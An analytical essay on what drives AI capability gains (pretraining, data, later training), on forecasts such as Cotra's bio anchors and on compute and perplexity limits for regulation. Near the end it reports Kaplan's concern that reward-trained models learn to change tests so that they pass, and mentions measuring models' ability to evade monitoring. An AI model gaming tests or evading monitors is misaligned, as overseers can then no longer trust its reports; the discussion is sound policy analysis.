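Suppose an open developer fine-tunes the same base model twice, on a closed model's answers in 2025 and on its successor's answers in 2026. The second version scores 5 points higher, entirely because the successor was pretrained better. Since the open model's loss has not changed, all 5 points would count as progress at a fixed loss under Ivanov's equation. Open developers do a lot of fine-tuning on closed models' answers, and Patel thinks this is why they stay only about four months behind.

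More computation at answer time can also raise scores. The s1 model solved two more AIME problems when it was made to reason for longer, with no change to its weights. If newer open models write longer reasoning than older ones, their scores rise at the same loss, but each answer takes more computation.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of a base model. A developer who adds a lot of mathematics during midtraining may produce a base model that is only slightly better at predicting ordinary text but much easier to train into a good reasoner. That improvement would also count towards the 6.9 points, even though it happened before the later stages began.

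The equation also adds the two contributions together, which implies that a year of better methods helps a weak base model as much as a strong one. The experiments with Ring-Zero and with Cursor's smaller model suggest otherwise, since in both a better base gained more from the same reinforcement learning. If the contributions multiply, we can't assign each a fixed percentage of the progress, though we can still ask how much a further improvement in either would add.

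The 52% figure comes from dividing 6.9 points, which describe all 19 models, by 13.3 points, which describe only the record-holders, so it isn't a share of a single total. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models, which have no stronger model to copy. At OpenAI, nearly all of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came at a fixed loss, but 2026 may turn out very differently. I think the 52% is fairly good evidence that limiting a base model's loss would leave a lot of room for improvement, but weak evidence about what later training could do alone.

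### Counting improvements in compute

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for comparing improvements as different as a better prompt and a better corpus. It is how many times as much training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the new method. If a new way of prompting raises a score from 60 to 70, and a training run five times as large would do the same, the prompting method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Davidson's team reviewed published results for methods such as tool use and prompting and estimated that most had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning for these methods usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

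Those estimates predate reasoning models, and converting large gains into equivalent compute gives very different results depending on the assumed scaling rate. Suppose GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4o to score 10 points more, and each further 10 points would take another tenfold increase. Then o3's 22-point gain would be equivalent to using 10^2.2, or about 160, times GPT-4o's compute. If the factor were five instead of ten, the result would be about 35 times. OpenAI has not published how much compute GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 took.

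The same unit can be used to divide progress within pretraining between training recipes and text. Patel and Han collected a published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newer ones draw on the whole web, with trained classifiers choosing the most useful text. Patel and Han then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, such as a 2019 recipe on 2025 text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because a model tends to have the lowest loss on text that resembles its training data.

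With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text was worth 12.0 times as much compute and the newer recipes 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent of each other, so together they come to about

12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times,

or nearly a doubling every year for six years. On a logarithmic scale, which is the natural one for factors that multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

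The test's training budget was about 1/72,000 of Llama 3 8B's, and the benefit of better data may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han also think their test undervalues better recipes, because large training runs can fail in ways that small ones don't, for example when the weights suddenly receive enormous updates or the chips run out of memory. Much of the research on model design went into preventing such failures, and a change that saves nothing in a small run may be necessary for a run a million times larger.

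Data may also be harder to keep improving, because developers can't filter a fixed amount of web text indefinitely. Further gains may depend on synthetic data, which Patel and Han did not test, though they see no particular reason to expect it to fail. They also cite Greenblatt's observation that this kind of work suits automated researchers, which can train small models on different datasets and keep whichever dataset works best.

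Selecting text this way also brings pretraining closer to targeted training. A classifier that learns which pages raise test scores will favour, at least slightly, pages that resemble the tests. Some of the factor of 12 may therefore come from a better match between the text and the benchmarks, and the factor might be smaller on tasks that the collection's builders did not have in mind.

The start-up Magic, which wants to build models for coding and AI research, reports much larger savings. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares its base models with open ones on text that it had kept out of training. These are the company's own figures for how many times less compute its recipe needs to reach the same loss:

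| Open base model | Private code | Research papers | Worked mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 | 35 | 15 |

Magic's run that roughly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, compared with DeepSeek's 9.7 × 10²⁴, and cost around $500,000. Magic attributes the saving in compute to tens of changes in model design, training method and data selection. It tested each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, because many ideas that help tiny models don't help large ones.

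If others can reproduce the result, a small company can now afford a strong base model for some purposes. But the company would still be pretraining, only at a lower cost, since the run used about a fifth as much compute as Llama 3 8B. The figures also leave out the earlier runs and experiments that produced the recipe. Magic gives no breakdown of its training text, so part of the saving could come from text that larger models wrote, as it did with phi-1. Magic also puts less weight on subjects such as local news, sport and facts about well-known people, so a developer of a general-purpose model might save much less.

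Magic also ran a short course of reinforcement learning, without worked examples or a teacher model, on two of its base models, one with ten times as much pretraining compute as the other. On 400 unpublished competition problems, harder than those in AIME, the smaller model scored 31% and the larger one 72%. Pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Magic reports reinforcement learning compute as a share of each model's pretraining compute, so the larger model may also have had more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 65% on the same problems, and Magic presumes it had far more reinforcement learning.

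## What does each route imply for forecasts?

To predict that Magic's two models would score 31% and 72%, an outsider would have needed to know how much pretraining and how much reinforcement learning each one had. People who forecast AI as a whole have the same problem with many more companies, so they usually choose the input they think matters most and project it forward. Most of them start from one of three ideas about where capability comes from:

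- General ability rises with pretraining, so compute and pretraining loss are the inputs to watch.
- Developers add skills task by task, so progress depends on data, practice environments and tasks that a program can check.
- Someone will find a learning method that needs far less data, and the other inputs will then matter much less.

Pretraining and later training probably both matter, judging by their measured shares of recent progress. Considering each route on its own is still useful, because the two lead to different forecasts of how broad new abilities will be, how fast they will arrive, how much warning there will be and how long competitors will take to catch up.

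### If general ability rises with pretraining

If most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, one large run improves nearly all its abilities at once, including ones nobody aimed for. A hospital's next model would be better at both reading drug manuals and drafting letters, even though the developer hadn't trained it specifically for either. Progress would be about as fast as developers could add computing power and learn to use it well.

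There would also be plenty of warning, because outsiders can see chip orders and new data centres well in advance, and developers can measure a base model's loss before they start the later stages of training. Competitors would stay behind until they raised enough money for a similar run or the cost fell. But costs can fall quickly. Magic spent about $4 million scaling its recipe up tenfold, and reports that the resulting base model predicted text better than any open one. It estimates that a model that good would otherwise have cost more than $100 million.

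### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020, when she worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it had taken to "train" one. A summary by Epoch AI lists six answers, with the weight she gave each:

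| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with a brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
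| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, but with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The activity of all our ancestors' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. This is clear at once when the task is predicting a word, but it might take years when the task is running a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

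She then estimated how fast developers would close the gap. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years and the price of compute to halve every two and a half. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. These assumptions gave about an 8% chance that someone could afford a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she chose 2050 as her median.

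Six years later, the approach has held up well but the date looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why, using a 2025 review by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations to the medium-horizon anchor takes a factor of 10¹¹, so

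years needed = log(10¹¹) ÷ log(growth per year)

At 3.6-fold growth, this gives about 20 years from 2020, or roughly 2040. At 10.7-fold growth, it gives about 11 years, or roughly 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put the measured growth rates into a related model by Tom Davidson, that model's date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Most of the error came from efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which tripled each year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves up to ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image program had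 become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

"Efficiency" here means anything that lowers the compute needed for a given ability, including better text. In Patel and Han's small training runs, better text accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. So the best-known compute-based forecast was wrong mainly about efficiency, which chip purchases don't reflect, and part of that efficiency came from careful work on data.

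The anchors are harder to judge. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including the leading ones, each took under 10²⁶ operations to train. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020, 10²⁶ operations now would match about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020. That exceeds the lifetime anchor but is about 400,000 times smaller than the medium-horizon one. Models this far below the middle of Cotra's range already produce major results in mathematics. Either the middle anchors are too high, or much of the models' ability now comes from something other than pretraining compute.

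Cotra's method also had no separate place for reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Astral Codex Ten considers this change too small to explain much of Cotra's error, since her forecast spans many orders of magnitude. That argument is fair for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but weaker for forecasts of what next year's models will do.

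### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

Pachocki makes a newer forecast of the same kind, but uses loss instead of compute. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. The model that began producing major mathematics results was at about 0.76. At the fast rate that Cotra and Denain measured, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach that range in five to six months. At the slow rate of 2022–2025, it would take about three years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the acceleration of 2026 lasts.

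He also thinks 2027 could "conceivably" bring a rush of basic advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, overfeed.news reports. Because he said only "conceivably", a year without such a rush would not prove him wrong. Apparent advances could be hard to interpret too, because a company can lower a model's loss with a bigger run as well as with a better method. To show that the methods had improved, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute each model took.

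### If developers add skills task by task

A forecaster who thinks skills arrive one at a time would expect much more uneven progress. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how an engineer at Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed also quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says developers used to get "bundles of capabilities with each scale" and now have to work to unlock each capability.

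The speed of progress would then vary by field. It would be fast in software and mathematics, where a computer can check millions of attempts overnight, and slow in ward nursing, where it takes weeks to find out whether a patient got better and nobody has recorded most of what nurses do. Rapid progress in one field would therefore be weak evidence that another was about to speed up. More useful signs would be advertisements for experts, contracts for companies' internal records, and new practice environments for a particular job. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, the programming test, which suggests that forecasters should also watch tasks that developers aren't training for.

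Competitors would catch up quickly wherever they could copy a public model's answers. Patel thinks open developers keep up this way now. But copying gets harder if the data and the resulting model both stay private. If a bank trains a model on 20 years of its own loan decisions and uses it only internally, for example, competitors can't send it questions. Reed concludes that organisations with records of real work have more power than they realise, and singles out Europe, with its long history of science and industry. Reed also thinks AI companies may decide to take over whole industries one by one, partly to get the data.

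### How transfer changes the cost

Whether this route is slow depends mainly on how far training on one task helps with others. A simple formula shows why:

cost = tasks × cost per task ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the number of further tasks that each trained task covers. Suppose that office work consists of 100,000 tasks, that teaching each one costs $1 million (200 experts at $125 an hour for a 40-hour week), and that the industry spends $10 billion a year on this. These figures are all illustrative, though Patel's estimates of hundreds of experts per skill and tens of billions of dollars a year are of similar size.

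| *k* | Tasks to train | Cost | Time at $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $100 billion | 10 years |
| 1 | 50,000 | $50 billion | 5 years |
| 9 | 10,000 | $10 billion | 1 year |
| 99 | 1,000 | $1 billion | 5 weeks |
| 999 | 100 | $100 million | 4 days |

Two forecasters who agree on the number of tasks and the price of each could still disagree by a decade if they make different assumptions about how well training transfers to other tasks. An error in the price would matter just as much in proportion, but transfer is much harder to estimate because anyone can ask suppliers what they charge. In OMEGA, training barely helped with problems that needed a new strategy, while training on LIMO's 817 mathematics problems also improved the model's answers about science.

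The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that the sets of tasks covered by different trained tasks never overlap. If each trained task instead covers a random set of ten tasks, including itself, then training on 10,000 tasks covers only about 63% of the total. Covering 90% requires training on about 23,000 tasks, and covering 99% requires about 46,000. Developers can choose better than at random, but they don't know beforehand which tasks will help each other.

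Using an average value of *k* can also mislead. Suppose half the tasks are alike, with a *k* of 99, and each of the other half has to be taught separately. Covering the first 50,000 costs $0.5 billion and covering the rest costs $50 billion. With the average *k* of 49.5, the formula would give about $2 billion, roughly a twenty-fifth of the real cost. Most of the money would go to tasks that resemble no others, so models could do most tasks in an office years before they could do all of them.

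Better pretraining also seems to help a model learn more from the same later training, which would lower the cost per task or raise *k*. A forecaster who projects the cost from today's models would then be too pessimistic about 2028 models, even if developers still had to teach every skill deliberately.

Patel thinks software engineers face too many unfamiliar problems for AI developers to train models for all of them in advance. On that basis, he said in mid-2026 that he would be willing to bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028, largely because AI complements their work.

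The prediction is clear enough to check, but it only loosely tests the theory behind it. If AI makes software cheaper, people may order so much more of it that demand for engineers rises even if models generalise well. A large fall in that demand would be more informative, because it would suggest that models were handling the unfamiliar problems too.

### If someone finds a data-efficient method

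The third possibility is a system that learns from roughly as little data as a person does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) treats people as proof that such learning is possible and lists several ways to achieve it. Researchers could find better methods of training from scratch, make much better use of material in a model's input, generate more useful synthetic data, or replace today's designs altogether.

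Such a method would apply to almost any field, but the system would still have to learn each one. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would collect about 300 years of experience in four months. That might be too little for today's models, but it would be many careers' worth for a system that learned as efficiently as people do. Progress could therefore be slow until someone discovers the method, and then very fast across many jobs.

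The public might get little warning, because a developer could find the method without ordering more chips or buying more records. The best sign would be a jump in how much models can learn from a small, fixed body of text. The *q0* experiment matched a model trained on about 13 times as much text, so matching one trained on thousands of times as much would be a major change, though a company that achieved this might not publish it.

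How quickly competitors caught up would depend on how well the learning method was kept secret and how much computation it needed. Copying a model's answers wouldn't reveal how it had learned, but the method might fit on a few pages, and researchers who changed employers could take it with them. Hundreds of groups could use it within months of a leak if it needed little computation, but only the largest companies could if it needed a great deal, as *q0* did for its size. This route comes closest to the scenario Yudkowsky defended against Hanson, in which a single project finds the missing insight and gets far ahead of everyone else.

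### Can an intelligence explosion do without practice data?

The routes all bear on the dispute over an intelligence explosion, in which AI does research that improves AI, the improved AI does better research, and progress keeps speeding up. Reed and Forethought both expect AI to become able to do AI research. They disagree about whether a company could then develop AI that is better than people at nearly everything while working mostly within its own data centres.

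Reed thinks it couldn't, because nobody gets good at most things without practice. The web contains the actual work of programming, but for most jobs it contains descriptions, commentary and advice. There is no public step-by-step archive of how people closed funding rounds or conducted hostage negotiations. Reed compares training on such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A more data-efficient method doesn't solve this, because it still needs some record of the work to learn from.

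Reed then raises two difficulties with having AI simulate the missing practice. Researchers who can't observe a skill in the real world can't tell whether a model is getting better at it. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. An isolated AI that used such tests to improve itself might seem to improve quickly while mostly getting better at tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

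The other difficulty is that some information doesn't exist until people act. A company finds out what customers will pay by offering them a product, and the customers may not know beforehand. Reed, who spends weeks planning for the 12-hour board game Twilight Imperium, says the plans are usually worthless within five minutes of playing real opponents. If this is right, the most capable systems will come from slow, expensive use throughout the economy, and the rest of the world will have advance warning of them.

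Forethought replies that this confuses a trained network with the method that trained it. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Human brains evolved on the savanna but can learn string theory. So automated researchers could develop a learning method on programming and mathematics, test it on very different digital tasks such as World of Warcraft or government computer systems, and keep whatever transferred. That method would then learn real jobs from a modest amount of real data.

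This partly answers Reed's objection that isolated researchers couldn't judge a learning method without a varied set of real problems. Digital tasks are varied, and a company can add some real ones. But nearly all of these tasks have quick feedback and clear scores, so a method that works well on them might do badly where feedback takes months.

Forethought accepts that data shortages would slow an explosion down. Developers now improve their data largely by extracting what people already know, whether they filter text, hire experts or copy existing software. Once models are better than the best experts, they will have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer. They can do this because setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving it, but creating examples this way takes more computation.

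The second reason is that a new idea starts with little written about it. Models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, there will be only the AI's own account of it. The experiments on injected facts showed that a few documents teach a model very little, so the AI would have to write a large and varied body of text about each invention before the next generation could use it well. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

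Forethought thinks these costs make every step slower, but that each step can still be faster than the last. Suppose that without any data shortage, successive improvements would take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, for a total of 24 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, for a total of 36 months, and progress still accelerates. But this depends on the penalty staying about the same. If it doubled at every step, so that the first improvement took twice as long, the next four times and the one after that eight times, each would take 24 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought expects a steady penalty, mainly because every new invention arrives with equally little written about it, but it has no measurements of the penalty. It would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion.

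The paper's conclusion is also narrower than its title suggests. It concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the initial automation of AI research, because reinforcement learning may transfer so poorly that developers have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job. It also says that a shortage of computing power could stop an intelligence explosion, since some new methods only show their value in larger training runs.

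Getting access to data from real workplaces afterwards might take longer than recording it. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects that an AI company could pay for the records with shares, or train a model that only the customer may use, and that competition would push other firms to follow. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. A public hospital with strict privacy rules and no nearby competitor might take much longer.

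Forethought has the better argument about jobs that people already do, because employers can collect data by recording their workers. Reed is more persuasive about things that nobody knows how to do. Recordings of today's Alzheimer's researchers would show an AI how they work but not how to cure the disease, and the AI would still have to wait for the results of experiments on patients. Forethought's case also relies heavily on a learning method that nobody has found. Forethought is unsure how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. The largest data saving in the text experiments was about 13-fold, while the gap between models and people is at least tens of thousands-fold.

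Researchers could narrow the disagreement with an experiment, without waiting for an explosion. They could develop a series of learning methods using only programming and mathematics, then count how many examples each needs to learn an unfamiliar office job to a professional standard. If that number fell steadily, Reed's view would look much weaker.

### Limits on training compute

Governments that want to regulate the most capable models must choose what to measure, and their choice depends on the same question. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can try to show that the presumption is wrong. The total counts operations used for fine-tuning and generating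 synthetic data as well as for pretraining.

Such a threshold makes sense if ability rises with pretraining compute, but it needs regular adjustment. If efficiency triples every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations when the law came into force in August 2024 would take about a ninth of that two years later. Pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so later training would only have to add about 3% for it to exceed the threshold. Magic roughly matched it using a base model that took 1.6 × 10²³ operations, under 2% of the threshold. Higher thresholds have a more immediate problem. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ operations, and going by McCandlish's statement, many of this year's Claude models may fall below that.

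A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, such a company generally takes on a developer's obligations for its changes if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor would be far above that threshold, since its own training of Composer 2.5 used nearly six times as much compute as was used to train the open base model. Yang and colleagues would be far below it, since teaching Llama 3 8B their 265 articles took about 1/15,000 of the model's pretraining compute, or 1/5,000 of the threshold.

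The rule is sensible for deciding who has to do the paperwork, because treating every hospital that fine-tunes a model as an AI developer would be absurd. But it is a poor guide to danger if targeted training can add a skill with little compute. s1 turned an ordinary model into a strong mathematical reasoner with about seven chip-hours of training. Someone with good examples of a harmful skill might need no more than that, and would stay far below the rule's threshold.

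A data-efficient method could still exceed a compute threshold. The *q0* experiment saved data by using roughly 170 times as much computation as ordinary training on the equivalent text, and a very large model trained that way would easily pass 10²⁵ operations. The threshold would fail if someone found a method that needed little data and little computation, such as the one Steven Byrnes thinks could run on a single gaming chip.

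### Limits on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers limit what their models can do rather than how much compute they use. They would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Cotra has called perplexity a natural measure for such limits. Mowshowitz also quotes a commenter at METR who thinks perplexity would be much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A loss limit would treat Magic's model and DeepSeek's as about equal, while a compute threshold does not.

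Companies would first have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total penalty of 800. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other splits it into 1,200, its loss per token is 0.67, and it has crossed a limit of 0.70 without being any better. Dividing the total penalty by the file's length in characters would fix this, and several OpenAI researchers quickly said that this would be easy.

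Cheating may be a harder problem. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while hardly affecting the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could manipulate it deliberately. An inspector would probably need access to the training process as well as the reported perplexity.

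Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared limits but objects to relying on loss alone. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he too thinks a company could avoid the limit with almost no downside by changing its training so that the loss looks worse. A loss limit would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

His third objection is that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning. He thinks this carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour, because a model trained with rewards can learn to get them by the wrong means. For example, a model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to change the tests. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

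The strength of this objection depends on how much ability later training can add to a fixed base. If nearly all ability came from pretraining, companies would soon run out of improvements, and the limit would hold. Recent progress suggests that they would have a lot of room to improve, at least for some years. OpenAI's models improved between GPT-4o and o3 although their loss barely changed, and open models have also kept improving at a fixed loss. A limit on loss alone would therefore probably slow progress and shift it towards skills with practice environments, which may be the easiest for companies to sell.

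Companies could also use a pause to find better methods. Lorica lists this among Anthropic's concerns, and Stein-Perlman makes a similar point. The first model after the pause could then be much more capable than the last one before it, which would defeat the purpose of moving in small steps.

Kaplan suggests adding three measurements: the abilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Testing finished models would catch skills from reinforcement learning, but only after the company had trained them, and developers can game benchmarks. Tracking how much AI speeds up research might give some warning if automated researchers were nearing a more data-efficient method. Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap compute or make companies wait before they deploy new models. A cap on all of a company's computing, including experiments, would leave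 it no reason to move from pretraining to reinforcement learning, since both would count. The cap would also slow the search for new learning methods, but it wouldn't affect a group that needed only a few chips to find one.
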